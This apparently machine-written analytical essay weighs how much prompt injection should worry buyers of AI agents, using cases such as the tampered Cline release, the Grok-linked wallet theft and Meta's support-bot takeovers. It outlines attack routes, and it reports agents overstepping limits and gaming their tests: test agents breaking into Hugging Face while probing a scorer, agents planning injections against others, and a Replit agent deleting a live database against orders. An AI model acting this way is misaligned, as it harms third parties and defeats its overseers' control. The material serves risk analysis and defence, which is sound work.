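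On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an instruction to also install OpenClaw, the personal assistant. StepSecurity, a company that monitors published software, flagged the release 14 minutes later. Cline replaced it after about eight hours.

StepSecurity recorded roughly 4,000 downloads of the tampered version. The number of people affected may be smaller, since automated systems also download packages, sometimes repeatedly. But Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

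Rizwan calls the impact low. Cline found no malicious code in the release and no theft of user data, and the attack did not affect the company's more widely used editor extensions. StepSecurity is more concerned, because OpenClaw keeps running in the background after a user removes Cline, and on a company's build servers it could be running where cloud passwords are stored. Neither Rizwan nor StepSecurity reports that anyone used the unwanted copies of OpenClaw to do damage.

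The attacker's choice of program limited the harm more than Cline's defences did. With the same token, the attacker could have published a release that stole passwords from everyone who installed it. A buyer estimating *d* from the Cline case should therefore give little weight to the small loss, especially since a few enormous cases account for most losses from cybercrime.

The yearly calculation also misses cases like this one. Cline's users were harmed because an agent at their supplier had apparently followed a stranger's instructions. Someone who had kept their own copy of Cline away from untrusted content would still have received the tampered release.

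### What is proven about the route

Based on public records, prompt injection is the most likely explanation for the stolen token. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) searched an archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted bug report from 28 January. The report contained a planted instruction very similar to those in Khan's tests, but Khan says the account that filed it is not his. The account's owner closed the report within about five minutes and filed more test reports over the next few days.

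Khan was monitoring Cline's automated jobs and, between 31 January and 3 February, saw the nightly job fail in a way that suggested tampering with the stored files. The failures are consistent with an attack that began with the bug report and moved on to the publishing credentials.

But the records do not show the token leaving Cline's systems or connect the person who filed the bug report to the person who published the release three weeks later. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened. Khan called the bug-report workflow the most obvious way in, but he too was unsure. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have obtained the credentials but does not establish that this attacker did it that way. Bargury is more confident, and he reached his conclusions with the help of an AI investigation tool.

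The hostile bug report appeared 12 days before Khan published his article, so the article could not have prompted it. The attacker probably found Khan's test copy of the repository, which Khan confirmed had been public. In a later statement in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, Khan stresses that he did not test on Cline's own repository. If Cline had acted on his report within three weeks, the vulnerable workflow would have been gone before the attack.

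Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter (someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward) because the same account had just probed a test repository that another company had set up for bug hunters. The attacker's choice of a harmless program supports this. Even so, the tampered release was downloaded thousands of times without anyone's consent, so the attack was more than a proof of concept.

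### The wallet linked to Grok

The May 2026 theft involved two automated systems. Grok answers public posts on X, and Bankr carries out cryptocurrency transactions on instructions posted there. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and nobody at xAI managed Grok's wallet.

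The attacker posted a message to Grok, reportedly in Morse code, and Bankr treated the result as an order to send the attacker 3 billion tokens of a currency called DRB. A membership token in the wallet had expanded the wallet's ability to make transfers. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the membership token was a gift from the attacker. The details of the message are less certain because the attacker deleted it before anyone saved a copy, according to Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*.

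Bankr says about 80% of the $150,000 was returned and the rest, about $30,000, is in dispute. This is the clearest financial loss on record from prompt injection, but it is a poor guide to what a mailbox owner might lose. Anyone could try to take money directly from a wallet that acts on instructions in public posts, whereas an attacker who got into a mailbox would have to find something valuable and then turn it into money.

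The case is still useful to someone who connects two agents. Once Bankr acted on Grok's replies, a stranger's text could move money. An owner who assessed each system separately might miss this risk, because Grok only writes replies and Bankr takes orders only from the account holder. Anyone who assesses a mailbox assistant should therefore also assess whatever acts on its output, such as accounting software that pays the invoices it forwards.

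### Attackers who simply asked

The Instagram takeovers through Meta's support bot affected far more people than the Cline release and the Grok theft together. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora. All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password* reports that hackers reset the passwords of 20,225 accounts between 17 April and 31 May 2026.

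Whether the account holders were victims of prompt injection depends on the definition. They weren't if the definition requires the model to obey text it received as data, because the attackers typed their request to the bot as users. A human support worker who wasn't required to verify identity could have made the same mistake. An identity check would prevent it even if models could never tell instructions from data.

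A wider definition would count any text that gets an AI system to misuse its authority as an injection, and so would include the takeovers. Both definitions are defensible, but anyone counting victims should say which one they used, because the wider one raises the total from a few thousand at most to more than 20,000.

The takeovers don't change *a* or *s* for someone choosing a mailbox assistant, because strangers can't type requests to it as its user. They matter more to a company that wants to offer its customers an agent. They also put account holders at risk, who had no say in the purchase and couldn't protect themselves by declining to use the assistant, because the attackers were the ones who talked to it.

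### Agents that do harm without a hijacker

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. By that account, the break-in grew out of the task the agents had been given, and no outsider had to hijack them. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, which may have drawn some of them into the attack, but those messages came from other agents in the same test, not from a stranger trying to misuse them.

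The Hugging Face attack is therefore evidence about how agents behave when they pursue a goal with too much freedom. It doesn't count as a prompt injection, and a filter for hostile emails can't be expected to prevent a similar attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a related incident the same month. Willison quotes its finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 evaluation attempts. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In the most serious instance, a model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and planned an injection against other people's coding agents. These attempts failed, but they suggest that hostile instructions could one day appear without any human deciding to write them.

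Most agent accidents are more mundane. In TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a coding assistant that needed one access token repeatedly read a whole file of company passwords. It sent the file's contents to an outside AI service over ten sessions in three weeks. NordLayer, the security company that reported this, doesn't mention an attacker.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, made the best available count of harm by agents. They used AI agents to search the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and to check each report against the most detailed source they could open. Of the 253 incidents they collected, 199 met their criteria. Of these, 89 were researchers' demonstrations and 72 involved harm in real use. Among those 72, 62 had no attacker, two were prompt injections, and eight involved an attacker who used another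 method.

In one of the accidents, in July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a company's live database even though the user had repeatedly forbidden changes. Wang and colleagues recreated this and other incidents offline, and made a matching version of each that lacked only the hazard blamed in the incident report. Five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18 to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% of runs without it. All five caused more harm in the recreated accidents than in the recreated prompt injections.

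A coding agent's own mistakes probably deserve more of a buyer's attention than hostile strangers do. But the ratio of 62 accidents to two injections exaggerates the difference, because a company notices when its database disappears but may not notice when a thief copies a mailbox and leaves it unchanged. The rebuilt incidents only partly avoid this bias, because the researchers could rebuild only incidents that somebody had noticed and reported.

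### How counts go wrong

Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name. Another two records conflicted with their sources. For one of these, the headline claimed that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, so a count based on headlines would have included it, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error.

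Counting vulnerabilities as victims is a common error, because some or all of the flaws may have been fixed before anyone exploited them. When a company or researcher registers a flaw, it gets an identifying number and often a severity score from 0 to 10. The score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage it would do, so a flaw that nobody ever uses can still score very high. EchoLeak scored 9.3, but Microsoft reported no exploitation.

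News reports also describe research in the language of crime. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, has the headline "four July attacks, one shared flaw", but four research teams carried out those attacks. TechRadar's headline on ReLeak refers to a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but the article says the researchers found no real attacks.

Academic work can also blur the line between demonstrated attacks and real harm. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) analyses 36 "studies and real-world incidents" to argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware, but elsewhere it calls the same 36 "prominent incidents". The number of attacks that pass through at least four stages of its model is 21 in the abstract and 15 in the introduction. These discrepancies do not undermine the paper's argument about what such attacks can do,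 because a laboratory demonstration can establish that, but neither count shows how many people were harmed.

A single event can also appear several times. The AI Incident Database groups several articles about Cline under one entry, but a list compiled from the articles could count them separately. The Grok theft is even easier to count twice because reports value the same 3 billion tokens differently. The AI Incident Database lists one article that puts the value at $200,000 and another that puts it at $150,000, while Live Bitcoin News gives $174,000. The machine-written entry in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives two different ranges.

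Crimes committed with AI also don't belong in the count. Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026) covers criminals who used autonomous AI tools to steal the details of 185,000 payment cards. The prompt in the title was apparently the criminals' instruction to their own tools, not an injection. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* describes a similar operation in Latin America, where 400 is the number of institutions targeted, not the number breached. Both cases could worry a bank's customers, whether or not they have an agent.

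These errors mostly inflate the number of injections. Others make it too small, and they are harder to correct.

Victims may never notice an attack, because a hijacked agent can still finish the user's task, as many did in the *SecPO* tests. Even a large company with security staff can be slow to notice. Meta discovered the Instagram takeovers on 31 May, 44 days after they began, and The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* says hijackings reportedly continued for a day after the company announced a fix.

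A different kind of theft suggests how much can go unnoticed. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes a five-month experiment in which researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and links. Any use of a fake password would reveal that someone had seen the prompt. The researchers found signs of compromise at three or more providers. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred keys to cloud accounts and tried some within hours. The thieves had broken into the providers rather than using prompt injection, but real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, and those customers had no planted passwords to alert them to a theft.

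Companies that do notice an attack may keep quiet. Publicity can drive customers away, and a firm that lost no personal data may have no duty to tell anyone. The company in Adrien Merveille's story, whose log-reviewing agent stopped recording intruders, remains unnamed, so outsiders can't check what happened. Cline was unusual in publishing a detailed account of its own mistakes, though it had little choice by then because Khan had already published the flaw and the tampered release was public.

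### The missing denominator

Even a perfect count of victims would not give a buyer the probability of becoming one. For that, the buyer also needs to know how many agents were in use and for how long. If *k* cases are on record, *r* is the share of all cases that reach the record, *A* is the average number of agents in use and *T* is the period in years, then

$$\text{chance of a harmful injection per agent per year} \approx \frac{k}{r \times A \times T}$$

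Wang and colleagues report two cases over 22 months, so *k* is 2 and *T* is about 1.8 years. Nobody has published a good figure for *A*. Surveys come closest. In a Menlo survey quoted by TechRadar, 36% of consumers had given an agent access to their email and 20% to financial accounts, but these percentages don't measure how many agents read strangers' text every day. Because *r* is also unknown, the table uses invented values for *A* and *r*.

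| Share of cases on record | 1 million agents | 10 million agents | 100 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 900,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 90,000 |

The estimates in the table differ by a factor of 100,000, but all of them are below the break-even points of both the mailbox owner and the accountant. The mailbox owner, who gains $5,000 a year and would lose $50,000 per successful attack, breaks even at a 10% chance of a successful attack each year. The accountant, who would lose $1 million, breaks even at 0.5%. With a million agents in use, reaching the mailbox owner's break-even point would take about 180,000 harmful injections in 22 months, and only two are on record. Reaching the accountant's would take about 9,000. If each of those had cost $1 million, the losses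 would total $9 billion, which would be hard to hide.

The average understates the risk for anyone attackers would single out. Suppose all the harmful injections fell on the 1% of agents that handle other people's money. Their risk would be 100 times the average, and in the bottom-left cell it would rise from one in 900 to one in nine a year, far above the accountant's limit. With ten million agents and one case in 100 on record, their risk would be one in 900 a year, which the accountant could accept. So the accountant needs to know *A* and *r* to within about a factor of ten, while an owner with an ordinary mailbox can decide with much rougher estimates.

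Chance also adds error, since two recorded cases are consistent, at the 95% level, with an underlying average of about 0.2 to 7 over the same period. Excluding the Cline release because its route is in doubt would halve *k*. Both effects are small next to the uncertainty in *r* and *A*, so knowing whether the record contains one confirmed injection or four would do little to settle whether a buyer should install the assistant.

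## Whether the absence of a major disaster is reassuring

No publicly known prompt injection has caused a disaster. Some people conclude that the warnings were exaggerated, while others find it worrying because people who use a risky tool without trouble tend to become careless.

### The Challenger comparison

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, and hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had already found eroded O-rings after earlier flights. In her 1996 book on the launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why the flights continued. Orange Pill Wiki's *Normalization of Deviance* summarizes her account: the erosion began as an unexpected anomaly, and the engineers came to accept it through a series of small accommodations that each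 looked reasonable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a known hazard because it has not yet caused a disaster.

The Challenger disaster happened on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every flight had the same chance of disaster, the 24 safe flights before it could not rule out a chance as high as 12%. This is the same calculation that limits *s* after a run of failed attacks.

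*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* by Johann Rehberger, quoted by Willison (2025), applies Vaughan's idea to AI. It argues that companies let the output of unreliable models trigger consequential actions and, because this usually goes well, lower their guard or drop human review. They "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison himself worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused economic harm large enough to make headlines.

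There is some evidence that people do stop checking. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 paid developers who worked with a coding agent that asked for their approval. Partway through each session, the agent asked to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused. They may have been less careful than they would be on their own computers, and a single session can't show whether standards slip over several years. Still, a company that requires human approval may be getting much less protection than it thinks.

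### Willison's forecast

Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. He said he takes the risk himself, running agents with almost unlimited control of his computer and thinking "oh, it's fine" each time nothing goes wrong. The worst version he could imagine was a worm, an injection that infects a programmer's machine and adds itself to the software packages the programmer can publish, which then spread it to other people. He also admitted that he predicts a headline-grabbing attack every six months and that it hasn't happened yet.

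*163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* includes Willison's later remarks on his forecast. In May he suggested that Gemini Spark, a personal agent Google had announced, could be a candidate for the disaster "that we still haven't seen". On 8 August, after Anthropic published its results for auto mode, he wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year". He had not declared the forecast fulfilled in any of his posts up to 17 September.

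By December 2026, no publicly known event had clearly fulfilled it either. The tampered Cline release came closest to his description, since it reached programmers through a package they trusted, but it did little damage and did not spread by itself. Willison knew about it when he wrote in May that the disaster had not happened. He also knew about the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents when he wrote in August, so he evidently didn't count that. Someone who counted any agent failure that made headlines could say he was right.

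The more confident a forecaster was, the more heavily repeated misses count against him. Willison attached no probability to his forecasts. Suppose, for illustration, that he made six. If each meant a 50% chance of a disaster in the next six months, the probability of six misses in a row would be 1.6%. If each meant a 10% chance, it would be 53%. A 10% chance of disaster every six months would still deserve a warning, so the misses are better evidence about his timing than about whether the danger is real.

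### Whether access controls are enough

A security blogger who writes as chasepd calls prompt injection "very overrated" and argues that most of the harmful cases are caused by older kinds of software flaws. Ordinary software carries out the actions a model requests, so it can also block them. In one of chasepd's examples, a car dealer's agent agrees to sell a car for $1. The flaw is in the dealer's sales system, which accepts any price it receives, so a customer could have sent it the same price without the agent. In another, a user gets an agent to reveal someone else's records, which couldn't happen if the agent had only the user's own permissions.

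The argument works well for these examples because the attacker is the person using the agent. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a stranger and the agent has its owner's permissions. A mailbox assistant needs permission to read the archive and send mail, so a permission check would not stop it from forwarding a tax return to a thief.

Chasepd accepts that injection is a real danger where an agent can do a lot without its user watching, and gives coding agents and AI browsers as examples. A mailbox assistant that sends replies on its own also fits. One of chasepd's remedies is to require the user's approval before the agent uses a tool, but the developers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

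Controls outside the model can also have gaps. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that an injection could get files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, even though Cowork could contact only approved sites. In July Ayush Paul got Claude's chat product to reveal a user's name, home city and employer to a website, despite a rule limiting which addresses it could open. Anthropic closed that gap, according to Willison. Both were demonstrations with no known victims, and the controls probably stop many simpler attacks.

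Darley argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't the Main Problem in AI Agent Security* that injection gets disproportionate attention because it is easy to demonstrate. She thinks more of the risk comes from agents that carry data through a long series of steps, each of them permitted. Her company sells security for agents, but the record of 62 accidents and two injections gives her some support. Her argument is a reason to spend less effort on filtering prompts, but it is little reason to trust an agent, because she also expects every agent to take in something misleading eventually.

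### What attackers can earn

The economics of crime gives sceptics a better explanation for the missing disaster. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) starts from a puzzle about ordinary internet users. About two billion people were online, and most ignored most of the security advice they received, yet estimates put the share who had an account hijacked each year below 5%.

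Their answer is that most criminals attack crowds. Someone who wants to get into one particular person's account will look for that person's weakest point. A criminal who just wants money has to choose a method that pays across everyone it reaches, including all the people on whom it fails. The condition is

$$(1-f)\sum_i p_i\,G_i > C$$

where *p*ᵢ is the chance that person *i* falls for the attack, *G*ᵢ is what the criminal gains if they do, *f* is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, and *C* is the cost of attacking everyone.

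One example is using a dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of people do this, 1% have a dog whose name a program could find online, and 1% have a bank username that it could find. If these are independent, only one person in a million meets all three conditions. If 100 criminals try the method, they all get into the same few accounts and have to share the money. People can therefore use a terrible password for years without being robbed.

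Access to an account is also worth less to a thief than it seems. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) explains that banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on in a form that can't be reversed. The supply of accomplices limits the business more than the supply of stolen passwords does. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. A hijacked mailbox may contain password-reset emails for other accounts, but access to those is also hard to turn into money.

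Criminals also ignore an attack if an easier one earns them as much. When researchers found a way around the PIN on European bank cards, thieves had little reason to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards that had no PIN. Likewise, the people who took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot didn't need a hidden instruction, because they could ask the bot directly.

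So agents could plausibly remain vulnerable for years with few victims, but wider adoption could change that by making attacks profitable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal emails a million people, 1% of whom use the assistant the attack targets. If the attack works on 0.2% of those assistants, the criminal gets into 20 mailboxes. If one in ten of those contains something worth $2,000 to the criminal, the campaign brings in $4,000, which is a loss if it costs $5,000 to run. Once 10% of people use the assistant, the same campaign brings in $40,000, even though the assistant is no easier to hijack.

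Florêncio and Herley also find that careless people are protected partly because they are careless in different ways, so no single attack works on enough of them to be worthwhile. People who use agents may have less of this protection, because one flaw in a popular agent could expose all of its users.

The protection is also weaker for people who are obviously worth robbing. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs to find people whose high value is visible. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to be profitable. The attacker must then find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. An accountant who handles clients' payments visibly has such a trait. Criminals can also use their own agents to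 research targets, which may make personalized attacks cheap enough to send to many more people.

Finally, Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who want revenge, fame or political advantage. They quote the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's observation that "there simply have not been any big cybersecurity disasters" despite all the warnings. That was fair at the time, but in 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did damage commonly put at $10 billion. Western governments blamed the Russian military, which was not trying to make a profit. A worm like the one Willison describes would need only one author who was not seeking profit either.

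### Better models

The sceptics also argue that models have become much harder to hijack. This is true of the strongest ones, as the outside tests of Claude Opus 5 suggest. It weakens a forecast that Willison based on how vulnerable coding agents were. He didn't withdraw the forecast in August, partly because he thought malicious third-party software might still get past auto mode.

Less than three weeks later, Rehberger published the attack in which a coding agent ran harmful code from a download. He claims that it works against auto mode 80% of the time. Willison reports that in a few runs Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The agent didn't obey a planted instruction, so the result is compatible with very low injection rates. But it means agents could still suffer a disaster after injection had become rare, because attackers can look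 for other weaknesses. The kind of weakness matters little to someone worried about what a stranger could do to their computer.

### What three quiet years are worth

The two sides can work out how much a quiet record should change their minds if each first says how often it would expect a disaster. Suppose one person thinks that disasters happen once a year on average and another thinks once a decade. If they happen independently at a steady rate λ, the chance of having none in *t* years is

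$$P(\text{no disaster}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The probability of three years without a major disaster is 5% if disasters happen once a year on average, and 74% if they happen once a decade. Three quiet years are therefore about 15 times as probable at the lower rate. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now be 94% confident in the lower one.

This assumes that agents were used equally widely in all three years. If use instead grew tenfold each year, last year counts as a tenth of a year at today's level and the year before as a hundredth. The three years then equal 1.11 years at today's level, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 2.7. Both rates in the table are for today's level of use, and the table shows how confident a person should be in the lower one, given their initial confidence.

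| Yearly growth in use | Equivalent years | Likelihood ratio | Confidence if 50% before | Confidence if 20% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 15 | 94% | 79% |
| Doubling | 1.75 | 4.8 | 83% | 55% |
| Tenfold | 1.11 | 2.7 | 73% | 40% |

Nobody has a good count of agents in use, so it is uncertain which row is right. Tenfold growth is plausible, though. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, monthly Claude Code spending per developer rose twentyfold in nine months.

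Fast growth also makes the past a poor guide to the coming year. If use grew tenfold again, even the lower rate would mean an average of one disaster that year, with a 63% chance of at least one, so the person who has been right so far could still face a disaster soon. But a year without a disaster would be about 8,000 times as probable under the lower rate as under the higher one, making it much stronger evidence for the lower rate than the first three years combined.

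The disagreement matters more to some buyers than to others. Suppose each disaster hits 1% of users, an invented figure. At the higher rate of one disaster a year, the mailbox owner, who would lose $50,000 if hit, has an expected loss of $500 a year and a benefit of $5,000, and can accept that loss without deciding which rate is right. The accountant, who would lose $1 million, has an expected loss of $10,000 a year at the higher rate and $1,000 a year at the lower rate of one disaster every ten years, so whether to buy the tool could depend on which rate is right.

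### When attackers and models change

Exposure depends on how much the tools are used, how hard attackers try and how often their attacks work, so the calculation should weight each past year by the product of all three. If each year use grew tenfold, attackers' effort stayed the same and attacks became a tenth as likely to succeed, exposure would be constant and the likelihood ratio would return to 15.

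The likelihood ratio depends heavily on how fast models improve. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks and 18-fold in OpenAI's own tests. If models improved threefold every year while use grew tenfold, the likelihood ratio would be about 3.5. If they improved 18-fold every year, it would be about 230, because exposure would have been higher in the past than it is now, and no major disaster happened in those more dangerous years, even though the models were weaker. Neither factor is a yearly rate, so both results are only illustrations.

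More effort by attackers has the opposite effect. Researchers first became aware of criminal injection tools only in mid-2026. If few criminals were trying before then, the earlier quiet years are weak evidence of how agents would cope with a serious campaign. If attacks were unprofitable because too few people had agents, those years are almost no evidence of what would happen once attacks became profitable. Both people in the example would then have expected quiet years, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

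### What would change each side's mind

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues that events can confirm a prediction with no time limit, such as that a disaster is coming, but can never refute it. He had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, yet anyone who insisted that a thief would guess it could reply that it hadn't happened yet. As a result, he argues, security advice only accumulates, because people add precautions after new attacks but never accept a period without attacks, however long, as a reason to drop one.

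He also explains why the absence of a disaster is often weak evidence of safety. Passengers notice no difference between a ship with lifeboats and one without them unless the ship sinks. Attackers may leave a weakness alone while they have an easier route. And if an attack hits one person in a million each year, a study would need to follow millions of people for several years to find out whether a precaution helps. He recommends stating in advance the conditions under which the precaution should make a visible difference.

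Willison's forecast for 2026 partly meets this standard because it has a deadline. But he doesn't define how much harm would count as a disaster, so people could disagree about whether events like the Hugging Face break-in qualify. And if he renews the forecast every time it fails, the belief behind it is never tested. He could fix both problems by specifying a loss, a cause and a probability, such as a 30% chance that a prompt injection will cost its victims more than $100 million by the end of 2027 (these figures are invented). If several such forecasts failed while the use of agents grew and criminals were known to be attempting injection attacks, he should lower the probability.

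The sceptics' claims can be just as hard to refute. After any disaster, an investigator could find an access control that would have prevented it and conclude that injection was not the real cause. The Cline and Grok cases already allow that conclusion, because badly set permissions contributed to both. The economic argument has a similar weakness if its supporters explain every quiet year by a lack of profit and every attack by unusual circumstances. To make a testable claim, a sceptic would have to say beforehand which controls are enough, or how widely people could use agents before attacks became common. Repeated thefts from agents that had those controls would then count against the claim, as would a steady trade in tools for stealing from them.

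A single disaster should change both sides' estimates, but it need not settle the matter. At today's level of use, a year with at least one disaster is 6.6 times as likely if disasters average one a year as if they average one a decade. Someone who began undecided between those rates, then saw three years without a disaster and a fourth with one, would still be 69% confident in the lower rate if they assumed constant use, but only 29% confident if they assumed use had grown tenfold up to now.

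### How far the comparison fits

Vaughan's idea is a good comparison for how people respond to warnings about prompt injection. Researchers' demonstrations, like the eroded O-rings, show everyone involved that something is wrong, and the work continues because nothing terrible has followed. But relaxing a rule isn't always normalization of deviance. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it had evidence that the automated check would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study, and that human reviewers missed far more than the other 11%. A test of the safeguard is better evidence than a run of good luck, which is all a user is relying on when they turn off every check because last month went well.

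The comparison fits the hazard itself less well. Unlike a cold O-ring, which fails whether or not anyone gains from it, a vulnerable agent is harmed by an injection only if somebody decides to attack it. This favours the sceptics, since a weakness can remain harmless for as long as nobody wants to exploit it. But an attacker can also search for the conditions in which an agent fails, as if choosing the coldest morning for every launch, and can repeat a successful attack on other people at once.

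Harm from attackers may therefore come in bursts, which makes a record without disasters weaker evidence of safety. If disasters average one a year but come five at a time, a burst happens about once every five years. The probability of three years without a disaster is then 55%, compared with 5% if disasters come one at a time. After Challenger, NASA had time to ground the remaining shuttles and redesign the joint, but the tampered Cline release was downloaded thousands of times in the few hours it was available.

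## Waiting, limited trials and restricted access

An owner who fears a sudden burst of attacks can postpone buying the mailbox assistant, try it on a few unimportant messages, or let it read mail and write drafts but not send them. Each option leaves the owner free to give the assistant more access later.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop an area of wilderness before anyone knows how much people will value it undeveloped. If developers leave it alone, they can still build next year, but once they build, it is too late to find out that people wanted the wilderness. A planner who ignores the chance of learning more will therefore undervalue leaving it alone, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

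*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) extends the argument to pollution. A lake full of algae may not recover when the pollution stops, because nutrients recycle through the sediment and another fish may have replaced the trout. Similarly, an owner can withdraw an assistant's access in a minute but cannot retrieve a tax return it has already sent to a stranger.

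Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty. *Lectures on Real Options* (Pindyck, 2008) uses the example of an $800 factory that makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a 10% interest rate, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the company gives up a year's sales.

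According to Zhao's lecture notes, waiting has value only if the payoff is uncertain, the investor can delay and learn something by delaying, and the investment is irreversible or costly to reverse. The mailbox assistant only partly meets the last condition, because the owner can uninstall it but can't undo a theft.

### The mailbox assistant over three years

The earlier invented figures were a $5,000 yearly benefit from full access, two hostile emails a year and a $50,000 loss per successful attack. The owner now thinks there is an 80% chance that *s* is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 20%. If *s* is 0.1%, the expected loss is $100 a year and the assistant is worth $4,900 a year. If *s* is 20%, the expected loss is $20,000 a year and the assistant leaves the owner $15,000 a year worse off.

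An owner who grants full access at once and never reconsiders can expect, over three years,

$$0.8 \times 3 \times 4{,}900 - 0.2 \times 3 \times 15{,}000 = 2{,}760 \text{ dollars}$$

Now suppose that a decisive answer about *s* will arrive after six months. An owner who waits for it, then grants either full access or none, gets two and a half years of benefit if the answer is good and nothing if it is bad:

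$$0.8 \times 2.5 \times 4{,}900 = 9{,}800 \text{ dollars}$$

A third owner starts with a restricted version that is worth only $3,000 a year but, for now, is assumed to cause no losses. After six months this owner widens access if the answer is good and keeps the restricted version if it is bad:

$$0.5 \times 3{,}000 + 0.8 \times 2.5 \times 4{,}900 + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times 3{,}000 = 12{,}800 \text{ dollars}$$

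Much of the improvement over $2,760 comes from being willing to reconsider. An owner who grants full access at once but withdraws it after a bad answer can expect $10,260, slightly more than the owner who waits. This owner has about a 4% chance of a theft during the first six months, which works out to an average loss of $2,040, compared with a benefit of $2,500. Someone who could not easily afford to lose $50,000 might still prefer to wait.

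Fisher and Hanemann define option value in a way that separates these effects. Let *V̂* be the value of a first step when the owner plans to use later information, and *V*\* its value when the owner plans as if none will come. Then

$$\text{option value of holding back} = [\hat{V}(\text{hold back}) - V^{*}(\text{hold back})] - [\hat{V}(\text{full}) - V^{*}(\text{full})]$$

For the restricted version, the first bracket is $12,800 − $9,000 = $3,800. If the owner could never withdraw full access after granting it, later information would be useless, so the second bracket would be zero and the option value of holding back would be $3,800. If the owner can switch to the restricted version after six months, the second bracket is also $3,800 and the option value is zero. In that case, the only reason to start with restrictions is that the first six months are worth more with them ($1,500) than without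 them ($460).

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Full access, never reconsidered | Wait, then decide | Restricted version, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,760 | $9,800 | $12,800 |
| 1% chance that *s* is 20% | $14,100 | $12,130 | $13,700 |
| 40% chance that *s* is 20% | −$9,180 | $7,350 | $11,850 |
| Answer takes two years | $2,760 | $3,920 | $10,520 |
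| No answer within three years | $2,760 | $0 | $9,000 |
| Restricted version worth $500 a year | $2,760 | $9,800 | $10,300 |
| Restricted version still suffers a tenth of the losses | $2,760 | $9,800 | $11,600 |
| $1 million lost per success | −$229,800 | $6,000 | $9,000 |

Full access from the start is the best option only for an owner who is already nearly sure that the assistant is hard to hijack, with less than about a 1.7% chance that *s* is 20%. Waiting is least attractive when the answer takes a long time to arrive, because the owner gets no benefit from the assistant in the meantime.

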